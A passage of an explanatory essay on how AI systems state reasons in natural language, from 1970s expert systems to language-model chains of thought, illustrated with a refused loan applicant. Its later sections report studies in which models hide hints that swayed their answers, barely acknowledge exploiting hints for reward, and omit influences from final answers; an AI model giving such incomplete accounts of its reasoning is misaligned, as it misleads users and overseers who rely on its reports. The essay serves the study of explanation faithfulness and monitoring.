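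Professionals who know the subject can also fail to catch a bad model. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes the evidence that heatmaps can reveal a classifier's errors as thin. It cites a randomised study in which explanations didn't offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is slightly more encouraging. Experts who saw saliency maps alongside concept-based explanations were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without the maps, but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09).

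A rejected loan applicant is in a weaker position than a developer or a doctor because she usually sees the explanation of only one decision. If an accurate heatmap highlighted her postcode, she could object without knowing anything about neural networks. But if it highlighted her income, she would have no obvious grounds for complaint, and she still wouldn't know whether the bank thought it was too low, too irregular or mistyped.

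## How can a system state its reasons in natural language?

A written explanation can include information that a heatmap leaves out. An applicant who reads "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" learns which fact counted against her and whether it was too high or too low, and she needs no training to understand it. Programs have produced sentences like this since the 1970s, using methods that differ mainly in how the sentence is connected to the decision. The oldest programs translated the rules they had just applied. In many newer systems, a network trained on sentences that people wrote about similar cases writes the explanation after the decision.

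### Rules put into words

MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its knowledge was mostly if-then rules that its developers had collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN turned these rules into English. The developers built every rule from 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, whose blanks MYCIN filled in to translate a rule. One rule became a statement that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. Because the templates belonged to functions rather than whole rules, MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing new text.

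MYCIN recorded each goal it pursued, the rules it tried and why any of them failed. If it asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule that needed the answer and listed the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again brought up the goal behind that rule. The doctor could also type HOW to find out where a fact came from. The answer might be another rule, or "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

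Suppose a lender's program has this rule: if an applicant has paid a debt more than a month late and uses more than half of her available credit, there is strong evidence that she will default. After refusing our 35-year-old applicant, the program prints the rule with her details filled in. She types HOW and learns that the record of the late payment came from a credit agency's file, which she can check.

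A program can state its reasons by printing the same rule that it applied, so the explanation always matches the decision. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* contrasts this with "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. If somebody later changes the code but not the text, the explanation no longer describes what the program does.

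### Why users wanted more than the rules

Swartout worked on the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug, and found that an exact translation could be confusing. To explain how it had allowed for a patient's thyroid condition, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. The list steps were bookkeeping that a doctor would never think about, and the explanation never stated plainly that the program was going to lower the dose.

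A more serious problem was that the program could not justify its steps. In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run it and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The programmers had needed to know about this effect to write the code, but the program could run without that information.

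Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes the same gap in MYCIN, which he found when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also couldn't give a medical reason for the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which the developers had entered the rules.

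Mueller and colleagues recount that researchers later criticized the idea that replaying a program's steps explains its advice, calling it the "recap as explanation" myth. They also cite a ranking of 15 abilities that a medical program should have, in which explaining its decisions to doctors came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th. Doctors didn't adopt MYCIN partly because of its poor explanations, but also because a consultation took 20 minutes and the wards had no computer terminals.

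*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) gives some support to the demand for justifications. It compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with 20 practising auditors: traces of the program's steps, justifications for those steps and accounts of its overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most. This shows that the auditors found justifications persuasive, but it doesn't show that they understood the system better.

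Swartout's solution, a system called XPLAIN, was to have one program write another and record its reasons. The first program starts with medical facts and general principles. One fact is that high calcium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, as can too much digitalis. One principle is to give less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes the drug more dangerous. The program breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller and smaller goals until it reaches steps a computer can carry out. If a doctor asks about a step, XPLAIN looks up the goal, fact and principle that led to it and puts them into English.

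A lender with such a record could tell the applicant, "We add nine points for a late payment because borrowers who have paid late default more often." That reason would not prove that nine is the right number. Clancey's retrospective *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) describes such justifications as after-the-fact design rationales, which help people understand why someone wrote a rule but don't show that the rule is correct.

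### Templates for scorecards and networks

A lender can use templates with a readable model, even without an expert system. A program can calculate how much each fact contributed to the decision, rank the facts by contribution and put the top ones into a sentence. Our applicant got nine points on Chi and Birbil's scorecard for a late payment and six for using 60% of her credit, so the program could print: "We refused your application mainly because you once paid a debt more than a month late and are using 60% of your available credit."

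Even this simple method requires choosing how to rank the reasons. Suppose the letter has room for a third reason. If the program goes by points alone, the third reason would be her nine open accounts, which added one point. If it compares her with the best possible applicant, the third reason would be her age, because she is under 52 and doesn't get the two-point deduction that older applicants get. Both letters would describe the scorecard accurately, but an applicant can't tell which method the program used unless the letter explains it.

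For a neural network, the program first needs importance scores from a method such as LIME or gradient × input. Suppose the scores are 0.42 for the late payment, 0.31 for credit use and 0.30 for last month's spending. A sentence template with blanks for two reasons would leave out spending, although it scored almost the same as credit use. If the late payment mattered only in combination with high credit use, the sentence would not show that either. The sentence can be no more faithful than the scores, and the word "because" can make them seem more conclusive than they are. A developer could use a language model to turn the scores into smoother prose, but the model might add a reason that the scores don't support, such as that the applicant "struggles to manage her money".

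Researchers working on text have usually displayed such scores as highlighting. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers, of which 29 explained predictions by the importance of different features and only three used templates to show how a system had derived its answer. One system it describes, QUINT, answers questions from a database. It shows the user which query template best matched the question and which database entries filled the blanks. QUINT's templates are part of how it finds the answer, so they are more closely tied to the result than a template that a lender fills in afterwards.

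### Learning to write "because"

Templates produce stiff sentences, and somebody has to write them. A network can instead learn to write explanations from examples. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built an early system of this kind for photographs of birds. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier looks at the photograph and predicts the species. It also supplies 8,192 numbers that describe the picture.
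2. A second network, the generator, receives those numbers and the predicted species. It writes a sentence one word at a time, taking account of the words it has already written.
3. The system puts "This is a", the name of the species and "because" in front of the sentence.

The species is therefore fixed before the generator starts writing. The generator must then produce a sentence that fits both the picture and the label.

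The training data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five sentences for each photograph, or almost 59,000 in all. The people who wrote those sentences were only describing the birds. They were not explaining why a bird belonged to a species, so many sentences would fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore gave the generator two aims during training:

loss = difference from the human wording − λ × probability of the correct species, given only the sentence

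A separate program estimates the probability in the second term from the sentence, without access to the picture. This term rewards the generator for mentioning features that distinguish a species, such as the western grebe's red eye, and λ sets the weight of the reward.

Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences that five versions of the generator wrote for each of 91 pictures, with 1 as the best rank. Random ordering would give an average rank of 3.

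| What the generator received | Reward for distinguishing features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and species | Yes | 2.78 |
| Species only | No | 2.92 |
| Picture and species | No | 2.97 |
| Picture only | No | 3.11 |
| Picture only | Yes | 3.22 |

The bird watchers rated the full system's sentences, which were written for each photograph, highest. The runner-up was close behind, although it never used the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. A sentence can therefore seem like a good explanation of a decision while being little more than a description of the label.

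Hendricks and colleagues deliberately gave the generator wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, the generator described "a red belly and a blue head", although neither colour was in the photograph. The photograph still had some effect on the description. When they gave an orange and black oriole the same wrong label, the generator described a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat, and the red and yellow are close to the oriole's orange.

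A lender could train a similar generator on letters written by loan officers. Given the application and the network's decision, it might write, "We refused your application because of a past late payment." If most refusal letters in the training data mentioned late payments, it might write the same to someone who had never paid late. Even if the applicant had paid late, nothing in the training would check whether the network had used that fact. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by distinguishing "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the evidence fits the output. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

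### Adding a pointing map

Park and colleagues, in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), trained a model on explanations written by people and had it also point to the evidence. They collected two datasets, VQA-X, which has questions about pictures, and ACT-X, which has pictures of people's activities. *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier account of the project, reports that annotators saw a picture, a question and its answer, and wrote what should come after the word "because". Annotators also outlined the parts of pictures that justified the answers. VQA-X contains 41,817 explanations of 32,886 question-and-answer pairs, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025). ACT-X has about 54,000 sentences, three for each picture.

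The model takes a picture and an answer, produces a map of the relevant regions and writes a sentence explaining the answer. To test whether the map and sentence helped, Park and colleagues asked people to judge whether the model had answered correctly.

| What people saw | Correct judgements, VQA-X | Correct judgements, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Explanation from a model trained on ordinary descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
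| Explanation from a model without the pointing mechanism | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Explanation from the full model | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The gains are large, especially for activities, and both the specially written explanations and the pointing mechanism contributed. But people can use such an explanation to catch a mistake without learning how the model works. If the model answers "surfing" and explains that the man is standing on a board in the sea, anyone who sees a skateboard and pavement knows the answer is wrong.

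In the loan example, a system of this kind would print "because of a past late payment" and highlight an entry on the application. If it highlighted the applicant's postcode instead of the late payment, she would have reason to question the explanation. If it highlighted the late payment, the sentence and the map would agree, but she still wouldn't know whether either reflected how the system made its decision.

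### Should the explanation or the answer come first?

e-SNLI is the best-known collection of this kind for text. It adds human explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "Two men are playing chess" and "Two men are asleep", the label would be "contradiction", and the explanation might be that people can't play chess while asleep.

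A model trained on such data can produce its answer and explanation in either order. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, describe examples of both:

- **The answer first.** WT5 is a language model that receives a question as text and writes its answer followed by an explanation. Like the bird system, it writes the explanation after settling on the answer.
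- **The explanation first.** The best of the original e-SNLI models wrote an explanation and then used it to choose the label. Rajani and colleagues did the same for commonsense questions, using an early GPT model to write the explanations.

A system can write its explanation first and then use it to make the decision. For example, a lender could have one model read an application and write, "The applicant has paid late and is using most of her credit," and a second model decide from that sentence. If the second model saw nothing else, the applicant's postcode could influence the decision only through the sentence. She still wouldn't know why the first model chose those facts, and her postcode might have led it to write a more negative sentence. Luo and colleagues also report that e-SNLI's explain-first model sometimes gave explanations inconsistent with its predictions, so writing the explanation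 first doesn't guarantee that the two will agree.

These generators can also learn only from what people write. Two loan officers might well explain the same refusal differently. Luo and colleagues point out that if people give very different reasons for the same case, it is unreasonable to expect a model trained on those reasons to be more consistent. Developers often score the generators by how closely their wording matches a human explanation, which measures plausibility.

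### What a person would have said

Ehsan and colleagues went further and aimed for human-like reasons. Their method, which they call rationalisation, explains an AI system's action as if a person had taken it. They developed it using the video game Frogger, in which a player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. People played the game and explained their moves aloud. The researchers paired each remark with the move and the state of the game, then trained a network to translate these into remarks. When a separate AI system played, the network generated a comment on each move, such as "I waited because a car was coming."

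The AI player chose its moves using numerical estimates of future reward, but the translator had no access to those estimates. The comment and the player's calculation therefore have only the situation and the move in common. But the method is quick and gives an observer natural-sounding comments during the game.

A lender could ask experienced loan officers to talk through thousands of applications and train a translator on what they said. Our applicant might then read, "I was worried about the late payment, given how much of your credit you are already using." A loan officer might well have thought that, but no loan officer handled her application, and the "I" refers to nobody. This may be harmless in a game, but in a refusal letter it would present a loan officer's reasons as the system's.

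### A reasoning engine

Doran and colleagues propose adding a reasoning engine, a program that draws logical conclusions, so that users don't have to work out the explanation themselves. The engine would take the words or other symbols that a model produces with its decision, look up how they are related in a knowledge base about the subject, and deduce how they support the decision.

Suppose the lender's network outputs "refuse" with two symbols, "past late payment" and "high credit use". The knowledge base might contain these statements:

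1. A past late payment is a sign of difficulty repaying debts.
2. High credit use leaves a borrower with little to fall back on.
3. A borrower with both problems is likely to default.
4. The lender refuses people who are likely to default.

The engine can chain these together and print the whole argument, so the applicant can see why her credit use mattered. She can also dispute a particular step, perhaps by showing that she has savings to fall back on.

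Doran and colleagues' paper sets out a position, and they didn't build or test the engine. The proposal's weak point is that the network may have reached its decision without anything resembling statements 1 to 4, even if the engine shows that the decision follows from the symbols and the knowledge base. Swartout's XPLAIN also combined a program with a body of knowledge, but it generated the program from that knowledge, whereas here somebody would add the knowledge to a network that had learned without it. Doran and colleagues hope that methods for extracting logical rules from networks will help connect the engine's argument to how the network decides. Somebody would also have to write and maintain the knowledge base, which was much of the work of developing expert systems.

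### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model can write the explanation itself, without a separate generator. Luo and colleagues note that developers can obtain explanations by giving a large model a few examples in its prompt. Suppose a lender gives a model a loan application and the lending policy, the model answers "refuse", and the lender asks why. The model receives the whole conversation, including its own answer, and writes a reply one token at a time, as it does with any other text.

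While writing, the model can attend to the hidden states it computed for the application and the answer. These hold some traces of how it reached the decision, whereas the bird generator's only traces were picture features and a label. But nothing requires the model to use these states. Its training data also includes many accounts of why banks refuse loans, and it could write a sensible reply from those alone.

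In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the lending policy includes Chi and Birbil's scorecard, the model might write down the points for each fact and add them up to 16, which is over the limit, before writing "refuse". It can use the intermediate results it has written down, much as a person uses scrap paper, instead of having to do all the arithmetic inside its layers before writing the first word of its answer.

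The chain can therefore help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But when the model writes "refuse", it can still attend directly to every line of the application, including the postcode, whether or not the chain mentions it. The developer may also have trained the model mainly to reach correct answers, which encourages useful working but not necessarily a full account of its reasons. And some products show users only a summary of the chain, so the applicant may not see the chain itself.

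### Turning activations into text

Other methods try to avoid relying on what the model chooses to write. They take its activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers, and translate them into text. The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025 are one example. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a text and copy its hidden states from a chosen layer.
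2. They insert these into a second language model, usually a specially trained copy of the first, in place of ordinary words.
3. They add a question in plain English, for example "What is the model about to decide, and what is it considering?"
4. The second model writes an answer.

To learn this, the second model needs many examples for which the researchers already know the right answer. They can create some by giving the first model an instruction, recording its hidden states and asking the second model what the instruction was. The second model isn't given the instruction, so it has to infer it from the hidden states.

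A natural language autoencoder learns to describe hidden states without question-and-answer pairs. One model turns a hidden state into a description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. The two train together and earn a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt state matches the original. This ties the description to the hidden state, because a vague or irrelevant description would make the state hard to rebuild. But the description may also contain wrong details that don't make the reconstruction worse.

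For the refused loan, such a method might produce "an applicant with a past late payment who lives in a poor district". If the model's own explanation had mentioned only the late payment, this description would help an auditor decide where to look next, but it would not show that the district affected the decision. Luo and colleagues likewise note that probes, small classifiers that test what information a hidden state contains, may find information that the model doesn't use for the task. To find out whether the model used the district, the auditor would have to change the model's information about it and see whether the model still refused the loan.

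## Do written explanations give the model's actual reasons?

Written explanations often leave out something that changed the model's answer. Researchers can show this without looking inside the model by adding information that is likely to sway the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a loan officer types a note into an applicant's file: "I'd refuse this one, but I'm not certain." A language model reads the file, refuses the loan and explains that the applicant once paid a debt late. A researcher deletes the note and runs the model again, and it approves the loan. The late payment was in the file both times, so it can't account for the refusal on its own, and the model's explanation didn't mention the note that changed the decision.

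Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they biased prompts by, for example, making the answers follow a positional pattern or attributing one answer to an authority figure. These biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space wasn't the reason. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints a little more often, but the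 improvement then stopped. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
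3. The hint counts as influential if the model switches to that answer.
4. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the chain of thought openly relies on the hint.

Young also used a looser method, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. A separate keyword search checked the final answers. The table shows the results for five of the tested models.

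| Model | Hint disclosed in the chain, Claude as judge | Hint disclosed in the chain, keywords and panel | Hint mentioned in the final answer, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is nearly twice the one Anthropic reported, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. The model itself may also have changed. Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Across models, the rate was 79.4% for influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

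Tests that use only misleading hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### What the user sees

A refused applicant would probably see only the final answer, where disclosure can be much rarer than in the chain of thought. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested final answers in *Did the Model Use That?* They asked 1,708 factual questions and added a user's tentative guess, either right or wrong. They told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

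To test whether a guess influenced the answer, they also collected four answers to each question without it. They classed a guess as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the guess present but at most once in the four runs without it. They classed it as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

| Model | Credited the guess when it was influential | Credited the guess when it was not |
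|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

The last column is needed because a model that always credited the user would score perfectly in the middle one. GPT-5 mini nearly does this, so its closing line gives the user little information. GPT-5.5 does best overall, but it still leaves out almost half of the guesses that changed its answer.

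These rates describe final answers, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for chains of thought. They also come from a small share of the questions, because the models seldom followed a wrong guess. The guess influenced Claude Opus 5.5 in 126 cases, so its 10% represents about 13 answers. A user can rely on such a model to resist most bad suggestions, but can't rely on its answers to mention the ones it follows.

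### Editing the input or the reasoning

Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers think of planting. Researchers can test an explanation of ordinary behaviour by editing whatever it names as the cause. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, for example giving 2 to 9 where the correct range was 2 to 11. An AI system investigating the error proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused it. Renaming them "a" and "b" left the arithmetic unchanged but cut the error to one response in 30, as the explanation predicted.

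The model can also propose the edit itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to rewrite an input so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. For example, a lender's model might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had never paid late. A researcher could change that entry to "none" and see whether the model approves the loan. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this kind of check, among others, and found that results varied so much between models and tasks that people can't generally trust such explanations.

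Other researchers edit the reasoning instead. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. If a researcher changes "uses 60% of her credit" to "uses 10%" in the chain and the model still refuses the loan, that step probably had little effect on the decision.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies a similar test to explanations. The model answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session using the edited version. If the answer changes to the intended one, the original explanation counts as faithful. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues also expect the answer to shift when they contradict a faithful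 explanation.

However, a switch is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model may follow whatever text it is given, including an explanation it made up after deciding. The test shows that the explanation can steer the model, but not whether it steered the original decision.

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, the model may not say so. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning. The hints changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked to explain themselves, and almost never when the inserted reasoning was blatantly inappropriate.

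### Comparing importance scores

If an explanation gives the real reasons, the parts of the prompt that matter most to the answer should also matter most to the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applied this idea to questions about pictures. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied it to text on a much larger scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, with about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. They ranked the words in each prompt by how much each contributed to the answer, ranked them again by how much each contributed to the explanation, and compared the two rankings.

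Suppose a lender's model relied mainly on the applicant's postcode but wrote an explanation about her late payment. The rankings might look like this:

| Item in the application | Rank for the decision | Rank for the explanation | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Late payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Open accounts | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Admoni and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With *n* items, it is

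1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here that gives 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, which suggests that the explanation drew on different parts of the application. In one of the paper's real examples, a model chose "windy" as the answer to a question about sails. An explanation about wind filling the sails scored 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08.

However, this method can give a false explanation a good score. A model has to draw heavily on the postcode to write "her postcode played no part". If its decision also drew heavily on the postcode, the rankings would match even though the sentence is false.

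### Why the tests disagree

Each type of test depends on a different assumption.

| Test | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Whether the model discloses an influence that researchers added | Disclosing planted hints is a guide to disclosing ordinary reasons |
| Edited input | Whether the explanation predicts the effect of a change | The edit changes only what it is meant to change |
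| Edited reasoning or explanation | Whether the answer follows the text | A model that follows the edited text also followed the original |
| Importance scores | Whether the answer and explanation draw on the same words | The scores are accurate, and using the same words means giving the same reasons |

One explanation can therefore pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the lender's model refuses an application only when it contains both a late payment and a negative note from the loan officer, but the model's explanation mentions only the late payment. That explanation is true but incomplete. It correctly fails the hint test because it leaves out the note, and it correctly passes an input test because removing the late payment would reverse the decision.

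Researchers can also get different results from the same type of test. For hints based on a professor's opinion, Young's stricter judge counted 53.9% of chains as faithful, while the looser method counted 97.3%. Many chains evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

Importance scores have a similar problem. For one Llama model on a set of commonsense questions, Admoni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.18 using LIME, which alters the text, and 0.42 using a method based on gradients. Each method also ranked the same five explanations. They describe the overall agreement between the rankings as moderate, but the two methods agreed on the best explanation only about 20% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

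Chance can affect hint tests too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose a model refuses an application in 30% of runs, and the loan officer's note has no effect. If a researcher compares one run without the note to one run with it, the decision will switch to "refuse" 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. In those cases, the note would seem to have influenced the decision, and the model's explanation would seem to have left that out. Using four runs without the hint, as Zhou and colleagues did, would lower the rate only to about 20%.

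Young reduced the problem by using settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model 30 times before each edit and 30 times after, which is safer because it shows how much the rate changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises another problem that repeated runs can't solve. Asking for an explanation can itself make a model's answers worse, so the model may behave differently when it has to explain itself.

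### Can training make explanations more faithful?

Developers can't train a model to explain its decisions faithfully just by giving it good explanations to copy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the right explanation depends on how the model makes its decisions, so there is no fixed set of correct explanations. For example, the explanation "Refused because of a past late payment" may be true of one lender's model but false of another's.

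Admoni and colleagues therefore used each model's own importance scores. They had the model write five explanations for each answer, then trained it to prefer the one that best matched the answer's scores over the one that matched them worst. For the larger of their two Llama models, the average correlation on commonsense questions rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy hardly changed. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average correlation to 0.107.

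The improvement was small, and it largely disappeared when the researchers measured importance by a different method from the one used in training. It is therefore hard to tell whether the explanations became more faithful or only better at matching one method's scores. Admoni and colleagues doubt that the model was exploiting quirks of the method, because a measure of similarity they hadn't trained on also improved. But that measure used the same importance scores, so its improvement doesn't rule that out.

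Alon, Zimerman and Wolf's *Faithfulness Serum* (2026) also relies on importance scores, using them to guide the text of the explanation. Any such method depends on the scores being right.

Zhou and colleagues got a larger improvement by setting a narrower goal. They ran each model with and without a piece of information, such as a user's guess, to see whether it changed the answer. They then corrected only the closing line of the model's responses, so that it named the information if it had changed the answer and read "none" otherwise, and trained the model on the corrected responses. The score averages how often the model credits information that changed its answer and how often it avoids crediting information that didn't, so a model that always or never credits the user gets 0.50. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It still left out 14% of the guesses that had changed its answer and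 wrongly credited 14% of the others.

Training the model to put the acknowledgement in its reasoning worked less well. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answer, so an applicant who saw only the answer would have gained nothing.

The training hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, raising Qwen3-8B's score there only from 0.62 to 0.63. That would matter to an applicant if a lender's instructions told the model to be strict with certain districts. When the model had trained only on users' guesses, its score for information from a search tool fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

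A model may get better at reporting its influences without learning to observe its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The predictions improved substantially, even for types of prompt that weren't in the training data. But when they trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on records of each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They found no evidence that a model had special access to its own reasons.

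Training models to write full explanations helped weaker AI systems predict the models' behaviour but misled stronger systems, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

### Is text read from activations more accurate?

Text from activation oracles and natural language autoencoders doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but it can still be inaccurate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into labelled features. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for three AI systems acting as the agent, and it still held after another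 model had searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

This seems to be because the tools' text lists what is present without explaining how it is connected. For Gemma's mistake with randomNum, the text might mention both parameter names and number ranges, but not that the names caused the error. The autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a model's behaviour.

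Earlier studies had found these tools useful, but mostly in models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. Such a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. If a bank's model reacted to an applicant's postcode, the postcode would not stand out in this way, because it is already in the application. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agent only to read activations, so their result is not evidence against methods that alter the activations and observe the effect.

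In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied confabulation, or invented details, in written explanations of a model's activations. They point out that when a natural language autoencoder is rewarded for rebuilding the hidden state, the reward can fail to distinguish descriptions with different meanings.

Suppose a hidden state is a single number. One description implies that the number is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Another implies that it is probably 0, with a one-in-eight chance each of −2 and 2. In both cases, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead reward a description for how well it predicts the whole range of possible states. On three families of models, this kept the descriptions just as useful while limiting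 the growth of confabulation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims, with changes that included drawing on several layers and positions at once. Their tests include checking whether the text reveals that a hint misled the model, the problem at the start of this section. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse. An autoencoder that rebuilds hidden states more closely therefore may not be better at revealing a model's reasons.

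### When an incomplete explanation is still useful

An explanation that leaves out a reason can still be informative about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other AI systems predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. At that rate, a reader who would have mispredicted 30 of a lender's next 100 decisions would mispredict about 20.

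This is consistent with the hint tests, because a model's explanation may describe its usual criteria well and still omit an unusual influence, such as the loan officer's note. An applicant could learn a lot from the explanation about how the lender generally decides, but she could not rely on it to find out whether her own case was treated unfairly.

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when a model can't do the task without writing out the steps. Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers correctly 95% of the time with a chain of thought and almost never without one. The correct answers must depend on what it wrote, and a reader can check the working. Baker and colleagues, whom Young discusses, argue that chains can be very informative for people monitoring a model even if they don't match its internal computation perfectly.

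*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) measured how complete a model's written steps are. A separate system received only the steps, without the original problem or the answer, and tried to work out the answer. Among problems that the model had originally solved, the separate system succeeded on 98.1% of primary-school arithmetic problems and 94.9% of questions about computer code, but only 38.5% of questions that required combining facts from several sources. These results show that written steps are often sufficient to reach the answer in arithmetic and code, but not that the model used them. A model that could solve the problem without writing anything might produce equally good steps afterwards.

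A model's written reasoning for a loan decision usually isn't guaranteed to contain its real reasons, because the model can write "refuse" without any working. Even if the lender's policy requires adding five small numbers to get a score, a capable model may be able to do so internally. To find out whether the decisions depend on the written reasoning, the lender would have to remove it or alter a figure in it and see whether the decisions change.

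### Are sentences better than heatmaps?

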